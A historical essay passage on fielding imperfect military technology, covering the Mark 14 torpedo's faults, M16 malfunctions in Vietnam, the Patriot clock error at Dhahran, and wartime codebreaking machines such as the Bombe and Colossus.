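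In an invented example, a device that would save 20 bombers a month is worth holding back if an enemy copy would do as much harm as losing 30. It is worth using once it would save 40 and a copy would do only as much harm as losing 10. Harris made this kind of argument in 1943, when the benefit, b, had risen with the number of British bombers and the expected harm from a copy, k, had fallen as German bombers went east. For the proximity fuze at sea, k was close to zero from the start because the enemy was unlikely to recover a dud. By December 1944 it was also low on land, since the Germans had little time left to make a copy.

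The comparison fails if the enemy invents the same thing independently, because the side that waits then gives up the benefit without protecting anything. It also requires leaders to estimate k, the harm from a weapon the enemy does not yet have. Window was harder to keep secret than the fuze, because a dud might sink or bury itself in mud, but every raid with Window would scatter millions of strips across Germany for anyone to pick up.

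Bomber Command lost bombers and crews that Window would have saved had it been used earlier. To count them, a historian would have to estimate how many of the command's losses in early 1943 were due to German radar and how soon the Germans would have found a way around the strips. The benefit of the delay is equally uncertain, because it depends on the air raids Germany might have made on Britain if British radar had been blinded.

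## How fast combat exposes a fault: the Mark 14 torpedo, the M16 and Patriot

Fixing a weapon while it is in use works only if users' reports reach someone who believes them and can make the repair. Some of the proximity fuze's developers went to the Pacific with it, but American submariners had no such help when they went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo. The torpedo had three serious faults, and the Navy took 21 months to correct them.

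The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance began developing the Mark 14 in 1922 and had almost two decades of peace to test it. Its history is therefore good evidence about how quickly combat leads to a repair, but not about the dangers of hurried development.

### Why peacetime practice missed the faults

Each live test destroyed a $10,000 torpedo and probably the target, and the bureau was short of money. According to Matthews, it declared the design a success after two live shots, one of which failed. Enos, a navy captain who later managed another torpedo project, reports a single live test of the torpedo's magnetic exploder, in which the exploder worked.

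Crews did fire the torpedo in practice, but these exercises tested their aim and could not reveal faults in the exploder or running depth. According to *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an article by a former commander of US submarine forces published by the Council of American Ambassadors, crews filled the head with water instead of explosive so that the torpedo would float at the end of its run and they could recover it. They also set it to pass under the target to avoid damaging the ship. The bureau had measured depth in its own tests before the war, but Enos reports that its recording equipment was miscalibrated.

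The magnetic exploder was so secret that submarines received it only in the summer of 1941, and at first only the captain and the torpedo officer were allowed to know how it worked, not the men who maintained it. It was designed to explode the torpedo beneath a ship, where the blast could break the keel. The Navy had good reason to want such a device in the 1920s, because battleships had an extra outer hull to absorb a hit on the side. By the 1930s, however, the fleet had become too fast for submarines to accompany, and their main targets would be merchant ships. Matthews argues that submarines no longer needed such a risky exploder, but nobody changed the requirement.

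### Three faults, each hiding the next

- **Depth.** The torpedo ran about 10 or 11 feet deeper than its crew had set it. It often passed too far below a ship for either the magnetic or the contact exploder to work.
- **Magnetic exploder.** A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the exploder was supposed to fire when it sensed the distortion. But the earth's field varies from place to place, and the bureau had not tested the device where the field was very different from that at home. Some torpedoes exploded as soon as they armed, about 450 yards into their run. Others exploded about 50 feet short of the target or not at all.
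- **Contact pin.** When the torpedo hit a ship, a spring drove a firing pin along two guide studs into a small explosive cap. The pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit, the sudden stop pressed the pin against the studs, and the friction left it too slow to set off the cap. It usually worked in a glancing hit, so a captain who aimed perfectly was more likely to get a dud.

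While the torpedoes ran too deep, few hit a ship squarely, and the waves did not disturb the magnetic exploder. Once crews corrected the depth, the torpedoes ran in rougher water near the surface, and many more exploded early. An explosion 50 feet short of a ship threw up a column of water that looked like a hit through the periscope, so some captains reported sinking ships that were undamaged. Crews discovered how often the contact pin failed only after they disconnected the magnetic exploder and depended wholly on the pin.

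Each correction therefore brought a disappointing result, which anyone who doubted the crews could take as further evidence against them. Other torpedoes sank ships throughout this period, which made a design fault harder to believe.

### Twenty-one months

In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships, according to a television documentary that Matthews quotes. In late January 1942 the bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. The team blamed the crews for poor maintenance and training and called their captains unaggressive. A staff officer who was present recalled that the team's leader interrupted one crew's preparations and set a gyroscope backwards, an error that could have sent the torpedo off course. The leader found no fault in the crew's own work, but his report still blamed them.

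The bureau blamed poor aim and overcautious captains, and Enos accepts that both were real problems on some early patrols. But the bureau ran no test that could separate bad crews from bad torpedoes, and neither did submarine commanders, because torpedoes were scarce.

After six months of argument about the Mark 14 without a test, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, arranged one in June 1942. The submarine USS *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a fishing net 850 yards away, and it cut a hole at 25 feet. Over several shots, the torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet too deep. Crews had already fired more than 800 in combat. The Bureau of Ordnance objected that Lockwood's test torpedoes had the wrong weight distribution, so he corrected it and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then wrote to the bureau,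 which conceded the fault on 1 August, six weeks after Lockwood's first shots.

The magnetic exploder took longer to fix, partly because Lockwood wanted it to work. One torpedo exploding under a keel might do as much damage as three or four hitting a ship's side, and torpedoes were scarce. In 1942 Lockwood refused to let captains disconnect the device, though some did so without permission. Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered it disconnected in June 1943. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop it and now commanded the submarines in Australia, was outside Nimitz's chain of command and kept using it until March 1944. The fix therefore took about 27 months to reach his crews.

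On 24 July 1943 USS *Tinosa* attacked a 19,000-ton Japanese whale factory ship serving as a tanker. A hit on the stern stopped the ship, and Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit then fired one torpedo after another at the motionless target in daylight. Of the 15 he fired, 11 hit but failed to explode. He saved his last torpedo and took it back to Pearl Harbor for inspection.

Lockwood, by now in command there, had torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island, until one failed to explode. A diver attached a line to the live warhead so others could haul it up. Technicians found that the pin had moved but struck the cap too weakly. To reproduce the fault, they dropped concrete-filled warheads fitted with exploders 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the first ten failed. When they tilted the plate so that the warhead struck a glancing blow, the exploders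 worked every time.

The repair was a lighter pin, which caused less friction. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made the new pins, and USS *Barb* sailed with 20 modified torpedoes on 30 September, just under ten weeks after *Tinosa*'s attack. Finding the cause and making the part therefore took only a small share of the 21 months. Matthews points out that the bureau could have run a drop test with a crane and a dummy warhead before the war.

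Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm the delay caused. Early explosions could reveal a submarine's position, and they probably contributed to the loss of one or two submarines, according to the Council of American Ambassadors article. Submarines eventually accounted for 55% of the Japanese vessels lost in the war. The repairs contributed to their improvement after 1943, but so did torpedo production, which caught up with demand in 1944.

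### What the torpedo failure rates measure

The published figures for the Mark 14 range from a third of shots failing to nearly all of them, because they measure different things.

| Event | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of Luzon, first weeks of the war | 3 ships sunk by at least 96 torpedoes | All three faults, poor aim, and several torpedoes fired at one ship |
| USS *Tinosa*, July 1943 | 11 duds from 15 shots | Mainly the contact pin, against a target that was easy to hit |
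| Kahoolawe cliffs, August 1943 | 1 dud from 2 or 3 shots (accounts differ) | The contact pin, in a trial that ended once there was a dud to examine |
| Drop tests, August–September 1943 | 7 failures from the first 10 drops | The contact pin alone, in square hits |

The 97% figure for Luzon includes torpedoes that would have missed even if they had worked perfectly, so it is not a defect rate. The *Tinosa* and drop-test failure rates are close, at 73% and 70%, but *Tinosa*'s attack is famous because it went so badly, and ten drops are a small sample. A true failure rate anywhere between about 35% and 93% could plausibly have produced seven failures in ten. None of these figures gives the rate for an ordinary attack, in which torpedoes hit at many angles. Captains' reports would not give it either, because captains mistook some early explosions for hits.

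### The M16 in Vietnam

A soldier knows at once when his rifle jams, unlike a submariner, who could rarely see what his torpedo had done. Even so, the US Army was slow to fix the M16, a light automatic rifle that began as a commercial design, the AR-15.

In 1963 the Army planned to buy no more than 85,000 M16s, mostly for airborne and special forces, and did little formal testing. As the war in Vietnam grew, so did the demand for firepower. By 1965 that demand left too little time for thorough tests, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), and in December the Army agreed to arm combat battalions in Vietnam with the rifle. The M16 therefore provides better evidence about wartime haste than the Mark 14 does. The Army and others ran about 250 tests in all, but only two in the tropics.

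Gas from the burning powder drives the M16's bolt backwards, which pulls out the empty cartridge case and makes room for the next round. A different powder can change how hard and fast the bolt moves. Time's *Powder Pains* reported that the Army learned in 1964 that DuPont could not mass-produce the original powder to the required standard. The Army approved a "ball" powder, with round grains, from Olin Mathieson instead. The engineers who tested it did not measure its effect on the rifle's rate of fire. In later tests the rate approached 960 rounds a minute, above the specified limit of 850. The bolt mechanism bounced as it closed, so some rounds did not fire, and the powder left more visible residue.

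In March 1964, before the Army approved the new powder, a representative of the manufacturer, Colt's, warned a joint committee of the armed services about the rifle's rate of fire. The Army's project manager for the rifle blamed Colt's quality control instead. After Colt's told officials that more than half of its rifles would fail if it had to use both powders, the Army let it test new rifles with the old powder and deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a minute. Troops in Vietnam used 99 million rounds up to September 1966, and 89 million of them contained the new powder. In January 1966 Colt's proposed slowing the rifle with a heavier buffer, the part that cushions the bolt's recoil. The new buffer went into production that December, 33 months after the warning.

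The M16 malfunction that troops found hardest to clear was a spent case stuck in the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge. The chamber was bare steel, which corroded in Vietnam's climate. A technical team that went there in late 1966 recommended chrome plating, which new rifles had from September 1967. The Army had sent 12 plated rifles to Vietnam for a trial, but when the team returned in May 1967, it could find only two of them and no useful records. An inspection of the Marines' rifles later found that about 65% were unserviceable because of pitted chambers.

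The M16's designer and an Air Force marksmanship unit had said users needed a special brush to clean the chamber. The project manager passed this on to senior Army commands in June 1963, but the Army did not contract for the brush until May 1966. In February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still did not have one, although there were enough in the country. In a survey of more than 2,000 soldiers early that year, 24% had received no training on the M16 before they arrived in Vietnam, and 23% were oiling their ammunition, against instructions.

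### The congressional inquiry of 1967

According to an essay excerpted on Bunk, an American history website, soldiers complained about the M16 in letters to their parents, and enough parents forwarded the letters to their congressmen that the House Armed Services Committee opened an inquiry. A subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord began work in May 1967 and reported in October. It found "serious and excessive malfunctions", blamed them mainly on the ball powder, and concluded that test data did not justify the change to that powder. It wrote that officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

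The Army's review panel agreed with the findings that malfunctions had been excessive, that repairs had been delayed without good reason, and that officials had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test. These admissions are credible because they went against the Army's interest. The panel denied criminal negligence and only partly accepted the finding about the powder. It agreed that the powder was the main cause if all malfunctions counted equally, but attributed the stuck cases to poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers. The test records support this view, since stuck cases became less common after the change of powder, while failures to fire increased sharply. However, few of these tests took place in the tropics, and the panel warned that the data were not "hard".

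As with the torpedo, published failure rates for the M16 vary widely. The panel put the rate at 3.0 malfunctions per 1,000 rounds in the 1962–63 trials and 3.4 in 1968, or roughly one for every 15 magazines of 20 rounds. In one part of a large Army study in 1965–66, the rate was 20.56, or about one for every two and a half magazines. The later rifles in the 1968 figure had the new buffer, but those in the Army study did not. The study also used so few rifles that a single faulty one could distort the results. In four of the nine tests in harsh conditions, one rifle that often failed to eject its cases made up half the M16 sample.

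The panel argued in the Army's defence that the M16's automatic fire had helped units repulse attacks despite the malfunctions. That may be true, and if so, issuing the rifle early could have been right even though the repairs were slow. But the claim comes from the Army itself, which could at least have sent the cleaning brushes with the rifles.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery meant to protect the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's clock.

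The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf it stayed in one place, ran for days and faced Scud missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it should appear next and examined only that small area, called the range gate. If the Scud was outside the gate, the system could not track it.

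The prediction depended on time, and the computer introduced a small error when it converted its clock reading to seconds. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* works through the arithmetic:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second. After 100 hours it had counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10, or 3,600,000.
2. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal. The computer kept 24 bits and dropped the rest, so its value was too small by about 0.000000095.
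3. The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.
4. A Scud travelling at 1,676 metres a second covers about 570 metres in that time.

GAO reports that the range gate had shifted by 687 metres after 100 hours, which implies a faster missile, travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. The Scud would have been outside the gate at either speed.

This arithmetic does not fully explain the failure, because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to track a missile. If both times contain almost the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud moves less than 2 millimetres. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained why the errors did not cancel. The clock error had been almost harmless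 for years, until programmers adapted the software for fast missiles during the war. They added a more accurate way to convert the time, but inserted it in only some of the half-dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole 0.34 seconds remained.

GAO's account gives the dates of the repair:

- **11 February:** The Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running.
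- **16 February:** The office released corrected software.
- **21 February:** It warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long.
- **25 February:** The Scud hit the barracks. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The repair took 15 days from the first report. Engineers needed five of them, and most of the rest were spent finding aircraft and road transport in a war zone. From the start, crews could have worked around the fault by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The shift grew steadily, so officials could have calculated from the 20% shift after 8 hours that it would reach 50% after 20 hours, when the system could no longer track a Scud. They did not do so because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that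 long. If their message of 21 February had told crews to restart every few hours, this fault would not have stopped the battery from tracking the Scud four days later.

The 28 soldiers might still have died if the battery's clock had been correct. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the battery might have fired and missed.

### What made the repairs fast or slow

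| Fault | First warning | Repair begins to reach users |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 depth | December 1941 | August 1942 |
| Mark 14 contact pin | 1942 | September 1943 |
| M16 rate of fire | March 1964 | December 1966 |
| Patriot clock | 11 February 1991 | 26 February 1991 |

These cases suggest that L, the time to fix in the fielding rule, depends at least as much on who handles the complaints as on the weapon itself. The Bureau of Ordnance designed, tested and accepted its own torpedoes, so every complaint was also a criticism of its work. It could blame the users with some justification because some captains were timid, and the Army could do the same in Vietnam because many soldiers did not clean their rifles properly. A commander can find out whether the weapon or its users are at fault by having a competent crew use it under controlled conditions, as Lockwood did with his net. He could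 do this without the bureau's permission, and he needed only a few torpedoes, which he could recover afterwards.

The Israelis had recorded their Patriots' performance, so engineers in Alabama could check the fault themselves instead of relying on a crew's account. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Even good records are useful only if someone acts on them. The government inspector at Colt's factory tightened his checks on M16 chambers only after he read about the jams in the newspapers, about six months after the project manager had received reports of them. The Marines turned down the Army's offer of a technical team in November 1966.

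Users of some weapons see almost nothing they can report. Enos writes that the British took two years in the First World War to discover that marine growth was jamming the firing mechanisms of their contact mines. A crew lays a mine and leaves, so nobody is there to see a ship pass over it safely.

A navy that quickly accepts that its weapon is faulty may still take years to fix it. German submarines had the same three kinds of torpedo fault as the Americans, and the failures became impossible to ignore during the invasion of Norway in April 1940. A board of inquiry met within a week, courts martial convicted senior officials, and engineers rushed out a better contact exploder. But the torpedoes kept running too deep until January 1942, more than two years into the war, when someone discovered the reason by accident. Air pressure inside the submarine rose and fell during a patrol, and some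 of the air leaked past a seal into the torpedo's depth mechanism. The resulting error depended on how long the torpedo had been aboard, whereas the American error was fairly constant, so American crews could correct for it before anyone knew the cause.

Fixing a weapon quickly has its own risks, as the half-finished improvement to the Patriot's clock showed. The Army also introduced a new powder for the M16 in late 1966. The Pentagon finally tested the rifle in the jungle of Panama in January 1968, on the subcommittee's recommendation, and found that this powder caused malfunctions too. It then suspended the powder's use in standard rounds. The Army gave the Patriot an endurance test only after the war, although it had been changing the software since August 1990 and could have left one battery running for a few days at any time in the next six months.

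## When users can check the output: wartime codebreaking machines

British codebreakers used machines that gave wrong answers far more often than right ones, but the wrong answers did little harm because codebreakers could easily check each answer by trying it on an intercepted message. A right answer turned the message into German rather than gibberish. Few weapons let their users check results so easily, and American submariners could rarely see what their torpedoes had done.

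### The Enigma problem

The Enigma was a German cipher machine with a keyboard and 26 lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through three wired rotors to a reflector and back, and lit the lamp for the cipher letter. At least one rotor moved at every keystroke, so pressing the same key again usually lit a different lamp. A plugboard also swapped ten pairs of letters. A receiving operator with the same settings could type in the cipher text and read the message.

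The Germans changed the settings at least once a day. Army and air force operators fitted three rotors from a set of five, which gave 60 possible rotor orders. The rotors had 17,576 (26 × 26 × 26) starting positions, and there were about 150 trillion ways to connect the plugboard. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, multiplies these figures to get about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible arrangements.

Alan Turing, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, found a way to search the rotor settings without knowing the plugboard connections. That left 60 × 17,576 possibilities, or just over a million. A machine called the Bombe searched them.

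### How the Bombe searched

1. Codebreakers guessed a piece of the original text, which they called a crib. Routine messages often began with the same words. The Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could rule out any position where a letter of the crib matched the cipher letter beside it.
2. They drew a diagram linking each letter of the crib to its cipher letter. Some links formed loops, such as S to A to X to V and back to S.
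3. Operators wired a circuit of the same shape into the back of the Bombe. Each link had its own set of three rotating drums, which imitated the Enigma's rotors.
4. The Bombe assumed a plugboard partner for one letter, for example that a cable joined S to K. It sent current in on the K wire. If the assumption and the drum positions were both right, the current came back from the loop on K. If it came back on F, there was a contradiction, because S could have only one partner.
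5. Turing fed the contradiction back in as a new assumption, so the current went round again from F. At a wrong position it nearly always spread to all 26 wires. When it missed any wire, the Bombe stopped, and the operator wrote down the drum positions.

A Bombe took about 18 minutes to run through all 17,576 positions, and it could test three rotor orders at once. One machine therefore needed 20 runs, or six hours, to cover all 60 orders, plus the time to change the drums between runs.

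Each stop was only a candidate, since the current could miss a wire by chance. A clerk used a small checking machine to work out the other plugboard pairs that the stop implied. If both A and V needed a cable to G, for example, the stop was false. Codebreakers then set up the surviving candidates on a copy of the Enigma and looked for German outside the crib, because the Bombe had already picked out settings that would reproduce the crib itself.

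### What a weak guess cost

In *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys*, Frank Carter uses a computer to imitate the Bombe. A crib that gave a diagram with 14 different letters and no loops produced 2,373 stops over the 60 rotor orders, at most one of which could be right. A second diagram, also with 14 letters but with one loop, produced only 101 stops.

A loop helps because a wrong setting has only about a 1 in 26 chance of satisfying it. Dividing 2,373 by 26 gives 91, close to the 101 that Carter found. Turing had calculated how many stops to expect for each rotor order:

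| Loops in the diagram | 11 letters | 14 letters | 16 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 43 | 1.0 |
| One | 100 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Two | 3.8 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 |

In the master's thesis *Action This Day*, Weinbaum criticises Turing's method of estimating stops, but Carter's two results, about 40 and 1.7 stops per rotor order, are close to the predictions.

If a clerk needed five minutes to check each stop, the first diagram would have taken nearly 200 hours and the second about eight. Codebreakers therefore normally refused to run a diagram that would give more than about four stops per rotor order. *Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (1999), an edition of his wartime manual, puts the practical limit at five.

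In Carter's example, checks for contradictions cut the 2,373 stops to 16. German rules for the plugboard, such as a ban on joining neighbouring letters of the alphabet, cut the 16 to six. Clerks could reject most wrong answers quickly. Confirming the right one among the remaining six took longer and required skill and patience, because someone had to guess the missing plugboard pairs, look for fragments of German, adjust the guesses and try again.

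Longer cribs reduced the number of stops, but they were more likely to include a move of the Enigma's middle rotor, which happened once every 26 keystrokes at a point the codebreakers did not know. If the rotor moved during the crib, every stop was false. Carter puts the chance of this at 14 in 26 for a 14-letter crib, and quotes an estimate that a single diagram had at best about a 30% chance of success. That success rate was a scandal for a torpedo, but a failed Bombe run used up some hours of machine time and the codebreakers could try another crib.

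### Wrong answers and missing answers

A faulty Bombe could fail in two ways. In one, a broken contact could keep current from a wire it should have reached, producing an extra stop that the clerk rejected like any other false stop. Sometimes the clerk found a contradiction in the stop that the circuits should have made impossible, and technicians then knew to look for a fault in the machine.

A short circuit was harder to notice. At the correct position, it could carry current to the one wire that should have had none, and the Bombe would run past the answer without stopping. The clerk then had nothing to check, and the run looked the same as one with a bad crib. Even when answers are easy to check, users can't detect the ones a machine misses. The remedy was to test the machine separately. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history for the US National Security Agency, American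 operators tested their Bombes before each run.

Even a missed answer did limited harm, because the message stayed unread, as it would have without a Bombe. The harm from a fault, h in the fielding rule, was mostly wasted labour. When h is that small, fielding a machine makes sense even if it probably has a serious fault, provided its users keep their other methods.

### Victory and the diagonal board

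The first Bombe, which the codebreakers named Victory, reached Bletchley Park on 18 March 1940, according to Crypto Museum. Wilcox writes that it never became fully operational. Its circuit worked well only when the crib produced a diagram with at least three loops, and few intercepted messages provided such a crib.

Gordon Welchman, another mathematician, found a way around this. A plugboard cable that joins P to N also joins N to P. Welchman added a board of 26 × 26 terminals, one for each possible pairing, and wired each terminal to its mirror image. When current reached the terminal for P paired with N, it now also flowed to the terminal for N paired with P, and from there into other parts of the circuit. A false assumption therefore produced many more contradictions. With this "diagonal board", codebreakers could use diagrams with one loop, and sometimes none.

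The first Bombe with the board arrived on 8 August 1940, less than five months after Victory. By then codebreakers had broken into German air force and army messages by other methods, so the weak first machine had not left them helpless. They might have discovered its weakness without building it, by counting the loops in cribs from old messages.

The improvement also shows why engineers needed to know what the machine was for. Turing recalls that he and his colleagues asked electrical engineers for a device to test all 26 possible partners at once. The engineers were a few months away from a complicated solution using electronic valves when the mathematicians found their own. Turing admits that the engineers had been told "rather less than the essentials" of the problem.

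The British Tabulating Machine Company built about 210 Bombes for use in Britain. The early ones took six weeks each, but the company later finished one a week. Smith, in *Mechanising the Information War*, calls the effort "a fraught process" that depended on support from scientists and officials.

### Heath Robinson

The German army's high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, using a different cipher machine, the Lorenz. Teleprinters represented each character as five on-or-off signals. The Lorenz used twelve wheels to generate a stream of apparently random characters, which it combined with the message.

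Bill Tutte, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, worked out the machine's structure by January 1942 without having seen it. That November he found a statistical method for finding its settings. Two of its wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gave 1,271 combinations. If codebreakers removed the effect of these two wheels at the correct setting, a certain comparison between neighbouring characters gave the same result about 55% of the time, instead of 50%.

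For a message of 5,000 characters, a wrong setting would give a count of around 2,500 and the right one around 2,750. Fewer than one message in fifty would have any wrong setting that scored above 2,650 by chance. The right setting would therefore stand out, but someone would have to compare 5,000 characters 1,271 times to find it.

The counting was done by Heath Robinson, a machine that arrived in the early summer of 1943. Its operators named it after a cartoonist who drew complicated contraptions. It read two loops of paper tape, one with the message and one with the wheel patterns, at a thousand or more characters a second. Toothed wheels kept the tapes in step, but the paper stretched and tore at such speeds. If one tape slipped by a single character, the machine compared the wrong characters for the rest of the run, and the peak at the correct setting could disappear.

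The counts often differed when operators reran the tapes to check them. This check was easy but weaker than reading a line of German, since two runs could agree and both be useless. Still, Heath Robinson showed that a machine could carry out Tutte's method, and it gave the codebreakers practice while they waited for a better machine.

### Colossus

Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, proposed replacing the second tape with electronics. His machine would generate the wheel patterns and take its timing from the holes in the message tape, so there would no longer be two tapes to keep in step. The design needed about 1,600 valves, or vacuum tubes.

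Many at Bletchley Park thought such a machine would hardly ever work. Valves in radio sets failed often, and one failure could spoil a count. If a valve lasted 1,600 hours on average, a machine with 1,600 of them would lose one about every hour. Flowers also expected to need most of a year to build the machine, and sceptics feared the war might be over by then.

Flowers had used thousands of valves in telephone equipment before the war and had found them reliable if nobody moved them or kept switching them on and off. Much of the damage came from heating and cooling, so he planned to leave his machine running all the time. Bletchley Park continued with Heath Robinson machines, while the head of the research station let Flowers go ahead.

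The insider had the best evidence in this case, although people inside a programme often underestimate its faults. His critics were judging valves by their use in radios, which people switched on and off every day. The gamble also had a limited downside. If the valves had failed, Britain would have lost some engineers' time, but the codebreakers would still have had Heath Robinson.

Flowers's team had the first machine, Colossus, working in December 1943, about ten months after he proposed it. It reached Bletchley Park in January 1944 and did its first real job in February. The valves proved reliable, and it read 5,000 characters a second, a speed limited by the strength of the paper tape. An improved model with 2,400 valves was running on 1 June, five days before the Normandy landings. It was about five times as fast because it processed several positions at once.

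Bletchley Park had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war. With them and a great deal of work by hand, codebreakers deciphered about 63 million characters of German messages. Colossus found wheel settings but did not print the German text. Other staff worked out the rest of the key, so they usually noticed a wrong setting from the machine when they could make no sense of the text.

### The US Navy's gamble at Dayton

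In February 1942 the German navy gave its submarines an Enigma with a fourth rotor. This made the search 26 times as large, and the existing Bombes were far too slow for it. Britain promised the Americans a faster machine by August or September but could not make one work. On 4 September the US Navy approved its own machine.

Wenger, Engstrom and Meader (1944), in *Bombe Project History, April 1944*, recall that the request for approval called the project "a gamble". The three officers had run the project and were defending their decisions to a superior, so their account probably favors it. They are frank, however, about the risks they took.

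The Navy first wanted a fully electronic machine. Joseph Desch, the engineer in charge at the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, found that it would need about 70,000 tubes, more than forty times as many as Colossus. Meader's *Resume of the Dayton, Ohio Activity During World War II* reports that the company's engineers thought successful maintenance "highly doubtful". They chose a mostly mechanical design instead.

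The hardest part was the commutator, a wheel that did the job of an Enigma rotor. The fastest wheels had to turn at more than 1,700 revolutions a minute while 104 contacts touched a set of brushes. Desch's engineers wanted small wheels for the fast positions, but the Navy insisted on one size throughout because two sizes would have doubled the stock of wheels to about 40,000. Turing visited in December 1942 and judged the commutator tests inconclusive because the engineers had not checked whether the brushes bounced. Against the engineers' advice, the Navy then began production before anyone had proved the wheel would work.

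The doubts were reasonable. In early 1943 the prototype was still unfinished, and the Navy was wondering whether it had trusted the wrong people, according to ETHW's *US Naval Computing Machine Laboratory, 1942-1945*. The two prototypes, Adam and Eve, leaked oil and broke down after about two hours at full speed. Heat and spinning warped the plastic wheels. The brushes bounced, which caused false hits until the engineers added a circuit to filter them out. Wenger and his colleagues, however, write only that the prototypes were "immediately successful".

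On 28 May 1943 Phil Bochicchio, a Navy machinist, ran a real problem on Adam. Wilcox's *The Secret of Adam and Eve* reports that Bochicchio got a sheet of numbers that meant nothing to him, so he ran the problem again and got the same numbers. A colleague then got them from Eve. The repeated results showed that the machines were consistent, but two machines of the same design could make the same mistake. A few days later, codebreakers in Washington proved the numbers were right by using them to read a message. They replied that this one result had "paid for the entire project".

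Wilcox links that message to the sinking of a German supply submarine and three others that had come to refuel. But in her longer history, she writes that nobody can verify which submarines the message concerned.

The machines began moving to Washington in September, about four a week. By spring 1944 the Navy had 96 working Bombes, and the average delay in finding the day's submarine settings was 12 hours. Britain had built 18 four-rotor machines by then, but on average only three were running. The American machines spent about 45% of their time on problems other than the German navy's, at British request.

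The American Bombe was late, however, for the emergency that had justified the rush. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, started withdrawing them from the North Atlantic on 22 May 1943, six days before Bochicchio's run. British codebreakers had been reading many of the four-rotor messages since December 1942 with the help of books captured from a submarine. The new machines became valuable soon afterwards, because those shortcuts had stopped working by the end of June.

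### A correct decrypt could still mislead

Readable German showed that the machine had found the right setting, but not that the writer was telling the truth, knew what would happen next or had the authority to decide it. In May 1941 the British read a report by General Friedrich Paulus, whom Berlin had sent to inspect General Erwin Rommel's forces in Libya. Paulus described them as exhausted and short of supplies. Churchill pressed his commander in the Middle East to attack, and British offensives in May and June both failed.

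In February 1943 General Dwight Eisenhower's intelligence chief in North Africa relied heavily on decrypts and expected the main German attack in Tunisia to come farther north than it did. Eisenhower replaced him. Allied analysts were also misled by missing messages before the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. The Germans kept many of their orders off the radio, and the analysts took too little notice of the hints that remained.

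Better machines would not have prevented these mistakes. To catch them, analysts had to compare decrypts with prisoners' accounts, photographs and reports from the front, which took longer than spotting gibberish. But they at least knew what a German officer had written, whereas users of the Vietnam sensor network often could not tell what had set off a signal.

Commanders also could not use every correct decrypt freely. If Allied aircraft kept appearing wherever German submarines met, the Germans might change their cipher. The British therefore often sent a reconnaissance aircraft first, so that the Germans would think it had found them. Dönitz suspected that the Allies were reading his messages, but the German high command assured him that nobody could break the Enigma.

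### How far codebreaking shortened the war

Wilcox reports that some historians think the war could have lasted up to two years longer if the Allies had been unable to read Enigma messages. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence, suggested two to four years. Both estimates are counterfactual, and they concern codebreaking as a whole, which relied on hand methods, captured documents and German mistakes as well as machines. In June 1941, for example, captured lists of settings let the British read naval messages without using the Bombes.

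Sinkings in the Atlantic rose sharply after February 1942, when the Allies could no longer read German submarine messages, but nobody can tell from that rise alone how many ships the missing decrypts would have saved. German submarines had already begun a successful campaign off the American coast in January, before they changed cipher machines. The United States was not yet sending merchant ships there in convoys, and the lights of coastal towns made the ships easy targets at night. The Germans were also reading an Allied convoy cipher.

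Estimates of how many years codebreaking took off the war are even harder to defend. They depend on how long the Allies would have delayed the invasion of France, how fast the Soviet army would have advanced in the meantime, and what the Allies would have done with the people and factories that codebreaking used. If Germany had still been fighting in August 1945, the United States would also have had the atomic bomb, so the war in Europe would not necessarily have lasted the additional two to four years.

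## When users cannot check the output: the Vietnam sensor network

From late 1967 the US Air Force used electronic sensors to find North Vietnamese trucks in the forests of southern Laos. Unlike a codebreaker, an officer who read a pattern of sensor signals as five trucks usually couldn't find out whether he was right. Even after aircraft bombed the site, he seldom learned what they had hit. The Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in four dry seasons, and American officials argued over such claims for years without settling them.

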